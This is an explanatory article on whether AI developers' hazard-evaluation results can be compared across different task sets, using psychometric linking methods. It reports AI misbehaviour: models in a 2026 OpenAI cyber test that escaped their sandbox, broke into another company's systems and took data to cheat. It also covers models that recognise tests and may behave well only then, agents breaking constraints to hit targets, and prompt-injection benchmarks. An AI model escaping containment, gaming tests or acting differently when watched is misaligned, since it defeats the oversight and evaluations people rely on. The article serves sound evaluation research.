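# Comparing AI hazard results across developers who use different task sets

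## What does it mean for two developers' hazard results to be comparable?

A hazard result is the reported outcome of testing an AI model for the harm it could do. Before releasing one of its most capable models, a developer may test whether the model can break into a computer network, help a novice make a biological weapon or deceive the people who supervise it. Developers largely choose or write their own tasks, so when two companies publish figures for "cyber capability", their models have usually faced different problems under different conditions. The two figures are comparable to the extent that a difference between them reflects a difference between the models rather than between the tests. Examination boards, medical researchers and measurement laboratories faced this problem long before AI developers did, and many of the methods for dealing with it come from them.

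### What the tests look for

A dangerous capability test measures what a model can do or help somebody do. According to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, an impressive skill becomes dangerous when it weakens some obstacle between a particular actor and a particular harm.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes three common assessment designs in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). In a relative assessment, the developer compares a new model's scores on benchmarks (standardised sets of tasks) with those of a model already judged safe enough to release. In a bottleneck assessment, experts name a skill whose absence stops most would-be attackers, such as hands-on laboratory technique, and the developer tests whether the model can supply it. In a threat simulation, people work through a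 long stretch of a mock attack, some with the model and some without it, and the developer measures how much the model raises the success rate.

A propensity test measures what a model tends to do when it has some freedom to choose. In a "honeypot" test, for example, testers put the model where it could cause harm and seemingly escape notice, and they watch whether it does. Capability and propensity don't always go together, since an obedient model may help a criminal and a model prone to misbehave may be too weak to hurt anybody. But a single incident can be evidence of both skill at hacking and a tendency to use it unasked. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed such an incident, in which models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment, broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and taken information that helped them cheat on the test.

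Propensity results are harder to trust. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out that a honeypot can catch bad behaviour but cannot establish its absence, because a model might recognise the test and behave well only during it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo Research, an outside tester, could not treat its results on Claude 4.6 as reliable evidence of alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. If one developer's model recognises tests more readily than another's, equal scores may hide quite different tendencies to misbehave.

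### Why developers do not use the same tasks

Much of the variety in tasks comes from developers' threat models, which are their accounts of who might cause which harm, and how. The Frontier Model Forum observes that testing whether a model could help build a chemical or nuclear weapon takes different tasks from testing whether it could help steal one. Microsoft's safety framework, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes, begins with general abilities it regards as precursors of dangerous ones, such as long-context reasoning and spatial understanding. A deeper assessment then rates the model's risk as low, medium, high or critical. Other companies have their own schemes, and *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published policies.

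Secrecy keeps developers from simply borrowing each other's tasks. A good test of weapons knowledge contains some weapons knowledge, so sharing it could spread that knowledge. A public task may also end up in a later model's training data, and a correct answer may then show only that the model memorized it. In a letter about regulation in California, OpenAI (2025) pointed out that some testing requires sensitive information and national security expertise, and argued that national bodies could run reviews that a state could not.

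Benchmarks also become saturated. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses this term when many models score near the top and the benchmark no longer separates them well. Developers respond by writing harder variants or looking for new tasks, but they may do so at different times or in different ways.

Cost is probably a significant reason developers don't run each other's tests. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize spent between about $17,000 and $50,000 on each of the twelve configurations in which it ran a single model, and ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games with no dangerous content. Studies with human participants take longer and need experts on hand. A developer that has paid for its own suite of tests would have to pay again to run a rival's, if the rival will share it.

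### Why anyone wants to compare the results

Companies and governments already base decisions about releasing models partly on these tests, and some of the arguments involved compare one model with another. For example, a developer might argue that its new model is acceptable because it is weaker than one already on the market. If the older model belongs to a competitor, the argument holds only if the comparison between the two developers' results is valid.

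Public accountability raises the same need. OpenAI's public policy agenda lists state measures in California, New York and Illinois that emphasise public reporting on evaluations of catastrophic risk. People who read such reports will compare companies' figures whether or not they are comparable, and companies do it too. The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) notes that developers have sometimes compared their models with competitors' outdated scores, which made their own models look better.

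A shared safety limit, even a voluntary one, treats two companies alike only if a given score means the same thing at both. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September 2026, called for "common measurements" and common protocols for reporting incidents. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* that the proposed standards could cover how much research inside an AI company runs autonomously, which automated processes should trigger human review, and how to grade incidents by severity. They would not be licences, and each government would decide whether to adopt them.

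### A gap of 0.61

Suppose developer A's model solves 60 of 100 cyber tasks, and developer B's model solves 45 of 100 different cyber tasks. These scores alone don't show whether A's model is better at hacking, because the two models attempted different tasks.

It helps to convert the percentages to logits. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so A's model has odds of 60/40, or 1.5, and B's has odds of 45/55, or about 0.82. A logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1−p)), where p is the share of tasks solved. It is zero when p is 50 per cent, positive above that and negative below. A's model scores 0.41 logits and B's scores −0.20, a gap of 0.61.

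The point of the conversion is that percentages squeeze differences together near the ends. A rise from 50 to 60 per cent is worth 0.41 logits; a rise from 89 to 99 per cent, which removes ten failures out of eleven, is worth 2.50. Logits also allow a simple model of what a score consists of:

score in logits = capability of the model − difficulty of the tasks

Subtracting B's score from A's then gives:

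0.61 = (capability of A's model − capability of B's model) + (difficulty of B's tasks − difficulty of A's tasks)

We know the gap between the two scores, but not the difference in the models' capability or in the suites' difficulty. If the two suites are equally hard, A's model is ahead by 0.61 logits. If B's tasks are 0.61 logits harder, the models are equally capable, and A's model would also have solved about 45 of B's tasks. If B's tasks are one logit harder, B's model is more capable by 0.39 logits. The two scores fit all three cases equally well.

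Even this subtraction assumes that the tasks within each suite are of roughly equal difficulty. If half the tasks in a suite lie three logits below a model's capability and half lie three logits above it, the model solves about 50 in 100. A second model that is one logit more capable would solve 73 in 100 on a uniform suite set at the first model's level. On the mixed suite it would solve only 55, because it has little left to gain on the easy tasks and still fails most of the hard ones. The mixed suite's scores would therefore show a difference of 0.20 logits when the true difference is one logit.

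### What else sits inside a score

Chance affects the results. Reliability is the extent to which a test would give the same result if repeated, and a model's answers can vary from run to run. The choice of tasks adds more random variation. If each task counts as an independent trial, the 95 per cent confidence interval around the gap of 0.61 runs from about 0.04 to 1.17. More tasks would narrow that interval but would not resolve the unknown difference in difficulty between the task sets.

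A more awkward problem is that A and B may not be measuring the same thing. The construct is the ability or tendency that a test is meant to measure, as distinct from the score, and validity is the extent to which the test really measures it. A might understand cyber capability as finding flaws in code, while B understands it as moving unnoticed through a company's network. Two biology studies cited by CSIS illustrate the problem. In one, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. The other, a laboratory trial with 153 participants using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on whether people completed multistage work at the bench. These findings are compatible because writing a protocol and carrying one out are different constructs, so it would be a mistake to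 compare the numbers as if both measured the same "biological risk".

Elicitation is everything the tester does to draw out a model's best performance, such as using prompts, tools, repeated attempts and extra training. Its effects can be large. Barnett and Thiergart recount that GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5 per cent of the software flaws of one type in a security benchmark, then 71 per cent after other researchers built better supporting software around it without changing the model. That is an increase of 3.84 logits, more than six times the gap between A and B.

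The problem has persisted since that early model. ARC Prize ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 in two different harnesses, the software that controls a model's tools and memory. Astra scored at most 62.7 per cent with the plain harness that ARC Prize offers to every model, and 99.9 per cent with one that used OpenAI's own memory features. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that news coverage then compared the 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for an older OpenAI model, which had run in the plain harness. The two scores were not comparable because the harnesses differed, even though the tasks came from the same benchmark.

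The example of A and B avoids this problem by assuming that both developers elicit equally well, which we can't take for granted in practice. Developers can document how they tested, but that may not be enough to make their scores comparable.

### Which model, by how much, and over what line

Someone who compares two hazard results may be making any of three claims about how dangerous the models are, meaning how capable they are of the harm in question before any safeguards are applied. A ranking claim is that one model is more dangerous than the other. A size claim is that it is more dangerous by a certain amount. A threshold claim is that each model has or has not crossed a danger threshold, the level of capability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards.

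A rough estimate of the difference in difficulty between the two task sets is often enough to support the ranking claim. A's model is ahead as long as B's tasks are less than 0.61 logits harder than A's. If specialists who had read both suites could show that they were within 0.3 logits of each other in difficulty, the ranking would hold, leaving chance aside.

The claim about the size of the gap would be much less secure. With the same margin of 0.3, the true gap could be anywhere between 0.31 and 0.91, and the larger figure is about three times the smaller. A size claim requires an actual value for the difference in difficulty and a unit that represents the same amount of capability everywhere on the scale. The mixed suite above showed that such a unit cannot be assumed.

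A threshold claim compares each model with a fixed line rather than with the other model. In principle a developer can make one without linking its tests to anyone else's, by showing which score on its own suite corresponds to the danger. But where the line belongs depends on who is using the model. CSIS pictures the harmful outcome as a gate and an actor's resources as a ladder that reaches partway up to it. A state laboratory starts with most of the rungs and a novice with few, so the same model can be enough to get the laboratory to the gate but not the novice. If A draws its line for novices and B for trained experts, both can report that their models fall below the threshold, but they are referring to different thresholds. A result below the threshold is also weaker evidence than a result above it. A test can prove that a model has a capability, as Barnett and Thiergart argue, but failure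 may only mean that the testers did not elicit it.

Of the three claims, the size claim is the most demanding for any method of linking two suites. The size of the gap between two models implies their ranking, but not vice versa. A size claim needs the link to be accurate wherever the two models happen to score, whereas a threshold claim needs it to be accurate only near the threshold. But a threshold claim also requires evidence of what an attacker could really accomplish with a given model, which statistical linking can't provide. A regulator deciding whether two models need stronger safeguards therefore doesn't need to know the exact gap between them, but does need the threshold to represent the same danger in both suites.

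## Do documented procedures alone make results comparable?

The least disruptive way to make two developers' results comparable would be to let each keep its own tasks and standardise everything else: the prompts, the number of attempts, the tools, the grading and what the published report must disclose. Most official guidance so far takes roughly this approach. Good documentation deals with some large differences between scores, but it doesn't show how hard one task set is compared with another.

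### The case for leaving tasks free

If all developers had to use the same tasks, the tasks would soon become saturated or leak into training data, and developers would have a reason to optimize for them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that in ordinary capability testing, companies have sometimes tried several variants of a model to overfit a benchmark, which raises the score more than it raises the underlying ability. A single set of tasks would also suit some threat models badly.

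Variety in task sets is also useful. If every developer had to run the same tasks, a danger missing from those tasks would go untested everywhere, whereas a developer writing tasks for its own threat model might catch it. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 test for already defined risks and only two test for wholly unforeseen ones.

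Differences in procedure are large and fairly easy to fix. In the earlier example, developer A's model solved 60 of 100 cyber tasks and developer B's solved 45 of 100 different ones. Suppose B allowed one attempt per task, and a second attempt would have had an independent 45 per cent chance of success. With two attempts, the model would fail a task only if it failed both times, which happens about 30 per cent of the time (0.55 × 0.55), so its score would rise to 70. That is a gain of 1.04 logits, compared with a gap of 0.61 between the two developers' scores. Real second attempts usually help less, because a model that has failed a task once is more likely to fail it again. Still, a reader who doesn't know how many attempts each developer allowed can't rule out that the number of attempts explains the whole gap.

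Safeguards can distort a comparison in the same way. A company that tests its model with safeguards on may report a low score because the model refuses to answer, while a rival that turns them off reports a high score for an equally capable model. Readers can account for this difference if each company reports whether safeguards were on, which doesn't require sharing any secret tasks.

### What the guidance covers

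*STREAM* is a reporting checklist for chemical and biological benchmarks, written in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. A developer that follows it gives the number of test items and an example, explains how it graded the answers, and names the exact model version and the safeguards active during the test. The developer also describes its elicitation, reports the uncertainty and the number of runs, and compares the model with a human baseline or explains why it has none. If possible, it states in advance which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out. *STREAM* covers the quality of the reporting and explicitly excludes the quality of the tests and of any conclusions about risk. Two developers could therefore meet every item on the checklist with task sets of very different difficulty.

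The American standards agency NIST has drafted broader guidance, NIST AI 800-2, on automated benchmark evaluations of language models. It covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the agency released the initial public draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. NIST has since opened a separate draft on evaluating uplift, the extra help that a model gives its users, for comment until 22 February 2027.

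The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, completed in July 2026, gives the fullest treatment of comparability. The Network, formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, is made up of public bodies in nine countries and the European Union. *Best Practice* builds on the NIST draft, is meant for outside evaluators, and separates the grading of a model's answers from their generation. The Network says that grading should always be comparable, with the same criteria, rubrics and graders for every model. It says that how uniform generation should be, including the prompt and the model's settings, depends on the question. An evaluator should hold the prompt constant to learn whether it suits one model better than another, but may need different prompts to learn what each model can do, because a prompt that works badly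 on a model reveals little about its capabilities.

Dangerous capability tests are mostly meant to measure what a model can do, so standardizing them can't just mean using an identical procedure. The nearest equivalent would be to require equal effort at elicitation, but effort is harder to specify than a prompt. Under the Network's rules for elicitation, evaluators should adjust their prompts on one part of the tasks, typically 70 to 80 per cent, and report results only from another part that they have not looked at while tuning.

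AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by the British government's AI institute, says agreed practice "should enhance comparability between evaluations". It probably will when two models take the same test. The Network defines comparability in terms of comparing models, versions or points in time, and the advice about grading makes most sense when the models have answered the same questions. Graders can't use a rubric for virology protocols to mark an attempt to break into a computer network. The guidance also doesn't cover the interpretation of results, propensity tests, uplift studies or tests of agents, which are models that use tools and act over many steps. Many hazard results come from those kinds of tests. The Network plans to work on guidance for agents next.

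### A shift that documentation cannot detect

The earlier formula for a whole score also works for a single model and a single task. If θ is the model's ability and b is the task's difficulty, then:

log-odds of success = θ − b

This is the simplest formula in item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate ability and difficulty together. Now add some number c to the ability of every model that developer B tested, and add the same c to the difficulty of every task it used:

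(θ + c) − (b + c) = θ − b

Every chance of success stays exactly as it was. Suppose B tests an old model and a new one on an easy task and a hard one. It documents the whole procedure and repeats each test so often that luck no longer matters. Two accounts of its results, which differ by two logits throughout, fit equally well:

| | First account | Second account |
|---|---|---|
| Ability of the old and new models | 0 and 1 | 2 and 3 |
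| Difficulty of the easy and hard tasks | −1 and 1 | 1 and 3 |
| Old model's success on the easy task | 73% | 73% |
| Old model's success on the hard task | 27% | 27% |
| New model's success on the easy task | 88% | 88% |
| New model's success on the hard task | 50% | 50% |

Suppose developer A's best model has an ability of 2. It is one logit ahead of B's new model on the first account and one logit behind on the second. So B's results don't even establish which model ranks higher, the least demanding claim someone might want to make about the two.

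More testing by B would not determine the number c. With a thousand more tasks and fifty more models, B could measure very precisely how far its new model is ahead of its old one, but that distance is one logit on both accounts. A better description of the prompts, tools and graders would not determine c either, since the description would also be the same on both accounts. When the developers share no tasks and no models, even perfect documentation leaves the comparison undetermined. Medical researchers have the same problem when they compare drugs from separate trials with no treatment in common.

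A single shared task would make it possible to compare the two companies' results, provided it works the same way at both. The task's difficulty would have to be the same number in A's results and in B's, so nobody could shift B's results without shifting A's as well. A single shared model would also link the results, because its ability would have to be the same number in both. In practice, a comparison based on only one task or one model would be very imprecise.

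The only other way to fix c is to assume something about it. For example, if both companies drew their tasks at random from one large pool, it would be reasonable to assume that their task sets had equal average difficulty, apart from chance differences. But then the companies could no longer choose their own tasks.

### Twelve models on four benchmarks

In May 2026, Li, Fung and colleagues checked how much the choice of benchmark matters when one team does all the testing. Their paper, *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, compares twelve models' results on four benchmarks. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful requests. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. ODCV-Bench tests whether an agent breaks ethical or legal constraints to hit a performance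 target.

To see whether the four benchmarks ranked the models alike, the researchers used Kendall's W. Each benchmark ranks the models from safest to least safe, and each model's ranks are then summed. With m rankings of n models:

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

Here S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's total and the average total. Llama 4 Maverick could not complete AgentHarm, which left eleven models. W would be 1 if all four benchmarks had ranked those eleven identically, giving totals of 4, 8, 12 and so on up to 44, and it would be 0 if every model had the same total of 24. Four unrelated rankings give a W of 0.25 on average, because chance alone makes some totals higher than others.

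The result was W = 0.10 (p = 0.94), meaning that unrelated rankings would produce at least this much agreement 94 per cent of the time. Grok 4.20 was the least safe of the eleven models on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest rate of misconduct on ODCV-Bench, 12 per cent, but every AgentDojo attack on it succeeded.

This is weaker evidence against documentation than it may look. The benchmarks cover three different risks, and a model could legitimately come first on one and last on another. The sample is also small. With eleven models, W would have to reach about 0.46 to be significant at the 5 per cent level, so the check could miss moderate agreement. InjecAgent hardly ranks the models, since ten of the eleven scored zero. If tied models share their average rank, with the standard correction for ties, the published scores give a W of about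 0.2, still no better than chance.

The finding of no agreement also depends a good deal on AgentDojo, where GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all had an attack success rate of 100 per cent. Li and colleagues regard this as a real vulnerability in capable agents that follow every instruction they meet. If the AgentDojo ranking were reversed, W would be about 0.56 and the agreement would be significant. Another team therefore needs to replicate the finding before anyone relies heavily on it.

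The two prompt injection benchmarks are more informative than W because they are supposed to test the same risk. Every attack on AgentDojo succeeded against three of the models, but none of the 50 attacks on InjecAgent did. Random noise within AgentDojo doesn't seem to explain the difference, since the models ranked in much the same order across four of its simulated workplaces (correlations between 0.76 and 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement). If one company published only its InjecAgent result and another only its AgentDojo result, each with flawless documentation, readers could see 0 per cent and 100 per cent for "prompt injection" even if both companies had tested the same model.

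Results from different benchmarks can easily seem comparable because they often share a format. Yu and colleagues found that 79 per cent of the safety benchmarks they reviewed rely mainly or wholly on the percentage of cases in which something went wrong. Severity scales don't solve the problem. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish levels of harm, and 14 of those give a principled reason for where they set the levels. A report can accurately state that a model's worst action rated 3 out of 5 without showing whether another benchmark would have rated it 2 or 4.

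### Procedure still matters when the tasks are shared

Developers who use the same tasks still need to document their procedures. ProtocolQA, a benchmark of questions about laboratory procedures, began as a multiple-choice test. According to *STREAM*, OpenAI made the questions open-ended when it evaluated its o3 model, so that the test would be harder and more realistic. Random guessing would correctly answer about a quarter of multiple-choice questions with four options, but almost no open-ended ones. If two companies reported ProtocolQA scores but only one had made this change, their scores would not be comparable. *STREAM* cites the case as an example of model reports that substantially modify published benchmarks without clearly explaining the changes.

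InjecAgent results similarly depend on which form of attack a developer uses. The benchmark has a basic form and an enhanced one, and Li and colleagues chose the enhanced form because most models scored close to zero on the basic one. A developer that ran the basic attacks could publish a reassuringly low figure under the same benchmark's name. Hosting can also affect results. Some companies run a model at reduced numerical precision to save money, which the Network warns can materially change what the model can do.

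In the algebra above, a task that appears in both developers' suites fixes c only if it is equally difficult in both, and a change in the format, the attack or the hosting can alter its difficulty. Most methods of linking two suites therefore require documentation of these details, although documentation alone isn't enough to link them. Researchers can't yet count on having it. Among the 45 agent-safety benchmarks and related resources that Li and colleagues catalogued, 26 had no figure even for the number of tasks or tools.

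### Could developers document difficulty as well?

The best reply to the algebraic argument is that each company could document not only its procedure but also how hard its tasks are, which would supply the missing number.

Task difficulty can be estimated from how often models fail. A companion NIST report, AI 800-3, does this for individual test items, using the results of 22 models on three popular benchmarks. Those estimates can share a scale because the same models were tested on all three benchmarks. If B uses only its own models, it measures only how hard a task is for those models, and c is again unknown. Human baselines have a similar problem unless both companies recruit people of similar skill and test them in similar conditions.

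Difficulty can also be judged from a task's content. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation* (2025), Zhou and colleagues set out 18 rubrics for the demands that a task makes, such as reasoning or specialist knowledge. Each rubric describes what a task at each level requires, and a language model applies the rubrics to each task. A tested model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. Two companies that used the same rubrics could place their results on these scales without sharing any tasks or models.

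This could work, and the algebra doesn't rule it out, because the ratings add information that the success rates don't contain. But the ratings have to be accurate relative to the gap between the scores. Suppose they put B's tasks 0.4 logits harder than A's, with a possible error of 0.3 either way, so that the true difference is between 0.1 and 0.7 logits. Since A's score is 0.61 logits higher, A's model could be ahead by 0.51 or behind by 0.09, and even the ranking would be uncertain. If the scores were two logits apart, the same ratings would be accurate enough to rank the models.

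Someone would also have to convert rubric levels into logits. This requires results from models on rated tasks, which public benchmarks could provide. The conversion would also have to hold for secret tasks about weapons or hacking, where one missing piece of knowledge may matter more than the general level of reasoning. Developers should probably not rate their own tasks. A score looks less alarming if the tasks were easy, so a developer that wanted its model to seem safe would have a reason to rate them as easy.

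A different proposal is to publish results task by task. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that developers and researchers should release the content of each test item, the test conditions, the model's response and its score. OpenEval, a repository built to show that this is practical, contains more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. Others can use such data to find faulty questions, estimate how hard each item is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones, and check whether a benchmark measures one ability or several. This last check would help determine whether two suites measure the same construct.

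Records alone, however many there are, don't make A's and B's results comparable if they have no items or models in common. The records then form two separate tables, and anyone can still shift all the estimates in one by a constant c relative to the other. Releasing the items could connect the tables, because A could then run its own models on B's tasks. A repository can also connect two benchmarks if the same model has been tested on both under similar conditions.

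Unfortunately, the items in hazard tests are what developers have most reason to withhold. The Canadian AI Safety Institute argues for maximum transparency about methods but, as AISI reports, makes an exception for sensitive material such as datasets on chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Under *STREAM*, a developer can give the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's statement alongside its own report. An institute that received tasks from both A and B could rate them all with one set of rubrics. It could also ask to run one model from each company on both suites, which would test the suites' relative difficulty far more directly. But the companies would then be sharing tasks and models with the institute, so the comparison would no longer rest on documentation alone.

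## What kinds of link between tests exist, and what does each require?

If developers A and B let an institute run their models on each other's tasks, the institute still has to work out what it can conclude from the results. In educational testing, linking is any method of expressing results on one test in terms of another. Mislevy (1992), in *Linking Educational Assessments*, and Linn (1993), in *Linking Results of Distinct Assessments*, sorted these methods into a few kinds. The table lists them in the usual order, from strongest to weakest.

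| Link | How the two tests are related | AI comparison that might support it |
|---|---|---|
| Equating | Two forms of one test, with the same specification | Two random halves of one company's private suite |
| Calibration | Same construct, but different length, difficulty or precision | Two companies' suites for the same threat |
| Projection | Possibly different constructs, but the same models have taken both | Predicting success in a long mock attack from a quick question test |
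| Statistical moderation | Different tests and different groups of models | Rescaling each company's scores to fit its models' results on a government exam |
| Social moderation | Different tests, with experts judging the standards | Two companies' experts agreeing that their danger thresholds mean the same |

Mislevy warned against believing that statistical methods can make all tests comparable. The conclusions a link can support depend mostly on how similar the tests are and who has taken them.

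### Who takes which test

Kolen (1988), in *Traditional Equating Methodology*, describes three ways to collect the data for a statistical link.

In the single-group design, the same people take both tests. If they average 72 on one form and 77 on the other, the second form is about five points easier. Examiners have to vary the order of the forms because people get tired or learn something from the first one. The AI counterpart is to run the same models on both suites. Unlike people, models that start afresh each time don't get tired or learn from the first suite. This design also shows how closely results on the two suites correlate, which is some evidence of whether they measure the same thing. But it requires somebody to have access to both suites and all the models.

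In the equivalent-groups design, examiners randomly split a large pool of people in half and give each half a different form of the test. An institute could assign models to suites in the same way, but there are too few models for this to work well. Suppose it randomly assigned ten models to each suite, and the models' abilities had a standard deviation of one logit. Chance could easily make the two groups differ in average ability by 0.88 logits, which is more than the 0.61 gap between A's and B's scores. Reducing that margin to 0.3 would take about 86 models per suite.

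The anchor design suits developers who want to keep most of their tasks private. A's models take A's suite and a set of shared tasks, B's models take B's suite and the same shared tasks, and the analyst uses the shared tasks to link the two suites. This requires an extra assumption, because nobody sees how A's models would have done on B's suite. The analyst has to infer it from the shared tasks, which therefore need to cover the same content as both suites.

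### Equating

Equating makes scores on two forms of a test interchangeable. Kolen stresses that it corrects for differences in difficulty and not for differences in content. The linear method gives the two sets of scores the same average and the same spread. If x is a score on form X, its equivalent on form Y is:

y = μ_Y + (σ_Y/σ_X)(x − μ_X)

Here μ is the average score on a form and σ is the standard deviation, with both forms taken by the same group or by equivalent groups. Suppose a set of models averages 50 on form X with a standard deviation of 10, and 46 on form Y with a standard deviation of 12. A score of 60 on X is one standard deviation above average, so it converts to 58 on Y, and 58 on Y converts back to 60 on X.

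The equipercentile method matches the whole distribution of scores:

y = G⁻¹(F(x))

F(x) is the share of test takers who score x or less on form X, and G⁻¹ finds the score on form Y that has the same share at or below it. *Coming to Terms*, an interim report by a committee of the US National Research Council, gives the example of scores of 122 on one test and 257 on another, which the method treats as equivalent if both fall at the 75th percentile for the same population. Testing programmes do this with thousands of candidates. With twenty models, each accounts for five percentile points, so the top of the scale, where the most dangerous models are, would depend on one or two models.

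Anyone can apply these formulas to any two sets of scores, including scores from tests of hacking and chemistry. The result counts as equating only if the tests and the conversion meet certain requirements, of which five are usual:

- The forms measure the same construct.
- They are equally reliable.
- The conversion is symmetric, so that converting a score from X to Y and back returns the original score.
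- The conversion is equitable, meaning that a test taker of any given ability has no reason to prefer one form to the other.
- The conversion is population invariant, meaning that it comes out the same whichever group of test takers supplies the data.

*Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) adds the requirement that the tests be given under equal measurement conditions, and it requires reliability to be high as well as equal. For AI models, these conditions would include elicitation, so documentation matters here too. Moses describes the requirements as aspirations that real tests are unlikely to meet perfectly.

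A useful check on a link is population invariance, which means that the conversion is the same for every subgroup of test takers. Links between tests with different content tend to fail it. For example, mathematics makes up half of one combined SAT score that universities have compared with the ACT, another American college admission test, but a quarter of the ACT's summed score. Moses reports that the conversion between the two differs for men and women, largely for this reason. Two cyber suites could differ in the same way if half of A's tasks and a quarter of B's involved writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). A conversion based on models unusually good at exploits would then be wrong for other models. Dorans and Holland (2000), in *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests*, proposed measuring how far the links for separate subgroups depart from the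 link for everybody.

The best candidates for equating are forms made by dividing a single pool of tasks. An early example is the Army Alpha, an intelligence test the US Army used for selection in the First World War. Its makers assigned questions to forms at random, checked the forms' difficulty, and treated scores on the forms that passed as interchangeable. A developer could likewise randomly divide 200 private cyber tasks in half, use one half this year, and save the other for next year's model. If task difficulty had a standard deviation of one logit, the halves would typically differ by about 0.14 logits in average difficulty. Running some older models on both halves would let the developer estimate the difference and correct for it.

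But that would link a company's results only to its own earlier results, not to a competitor's. Two companies that write their own suites for their own threat models can hardly meet the requirements. An institute could write a single specification and give each company a different secret form of the test. It might then be able to equate the forms, but the companies would lose the freedom to choose their tasks.

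### How a noisy test breaks the exchange

Reliability is often expressed as a number between 0 and 1, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between test takers. The rest is error. Brennan (2010), in *First-order and Second-order Equity in Equating*, shows what happens when a linear conversion joins forms of unequal reliability. If errors are about the same size at every level of ability, then:

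error variance of a converted X score / error variance of a Y score = (1 − reliability of X)/(1 − reliability of Y)

Suppose a long suite has a reliability of 0.9 and a short one 0.6. Error then accounts for 10% of the variance in scores on the long suite and 40% on the short one. That is four times the error variance, so the typical error is twice as large on the short suite. If scores on the common scale have a standard deviation of 10, the typical error is 3.2 points on the long suite and 6.3 on the short one, even though the averages and spreads of the scores match exactly.

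If the danger threshold is set at the average score and a model's true level on the long suite is 5 points above it, the model has about a 6 per cent chance of scoring below the threshold on that suite, assuming bell-shaped errors. On the short suite, its expected score is only about 4 points above the threshold, because more of that suite's spread is noise, and its chance of scoring below is about 26 per cent. A developer hoping to avoid stronger safeguards would therefore do better with the short suite. The National Research Council's *Technical Aspects of Links* (1999) describes the same temptation among students. A weak candidate who is willing to gamble should take the less reliable form because it offers a better chance of an unrealistically high score, whereas the developer would be gambling on an unrealistically low one.

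Repeated runs reduce the error from variation in a model's answers, but not the error from having few tasks. Moses notes that exams made up of a few long written answers tend to be less reliable and to cover the subject unevenly. Tests in which a model works for hours on each of a few mock attacks probably have the same weaknesses.

The psychometrician Frederic Lord's strict definition of equity requires a test taker to have the same distribution of possible scores on both forms of a test. As Brennan recounts, Lord showed that tests with any error can meet this standard only if the forms are indistinguishable, which makes equating either impossible or unnecessary. Later researchers adopted a weaker standard, which requires only that the forms give the same average score and the same amount of error at each level of ability.

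### Calibration

Two suites can measure the same construct without being interchangeable. One might have 200 short hacking tasks and the other 40 harder ones. The usual way to calibrate such tests is to use item response theory to estimate the difficulty of every task on one scale, then estimate each model's ability from the tasks it attempted. According to the National Research Council, this requires many tasks that all assess the same material and a large, representative group of test takers, generally in some version of the anchor design.

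This kind of link produces an estimate of ability with its own margin of error. The estimate can support a ranking, and it can also support a claim about the size of a gap if a logit represents the same amount of capability all along the scale. The link doesn't make the raw scores interchangeable, and results from the less reliable suite keep their wider margin of error on the common scale.

Schools have long put tests for successive grades on one scale in this way. Moses reports that the growth such scales show can depend on the tests' content and the statistical method, and quotes a description of one scale as a "ruler that bends". AI developers may face a similar problem when they replace a saturated benchmark with a harder variant. If the old tasks mainly required knowledge and the new ones mainly require planning, a logit represents a different ability at the top of the scale than at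 the bottom.

Calibration is the strongest link that two companies' separate suites could plausibly support, but it requires the suites to measure the same construct. A shared threat doesn't guarantee that, as the two biology studies cited by CSIS showed. The correlation between the suites offers a partial check, though measurement error limits how high it can be. Suites with reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 should correlate at no more than about 0.73 (the square root of 0.9 × 0.6), even if they measure exactly the same thing. A correlation far below that limit suggests different constructs. A correlation close to the limit is weaker evidence of a shared construct than it looks, because newer models tend to beat older ones at almost everything. In a mixed group of old and new models, a hacking suite might correlate strongly with a chemistry suite.

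### Projection is not a conversion

Projection predicts a model's score on one test from its score on another, and doesn't require the tests to measure the same thing. It uses the linear formula with one change, which is to multiply by the correlation r:

predicted y = μ_Y + r(σ_Y/σ_X)(x − μ_X)

The National Research Council reports a correlation of 0.81 between two mathematics tests that 596 eighth-grade pupils in Virginia took. If two hazard suites correlated equally well, a model that scored 2 standard deviations above average on the first would have a predicted score of 0.81 × 2, or 1.62 standard deviations above average, on the second. Predicting back from 1.62 to the first suite would give 0.81 × 1.62, or 1.31, instead of the original 2. A linear equating function would give 2 in both directions.

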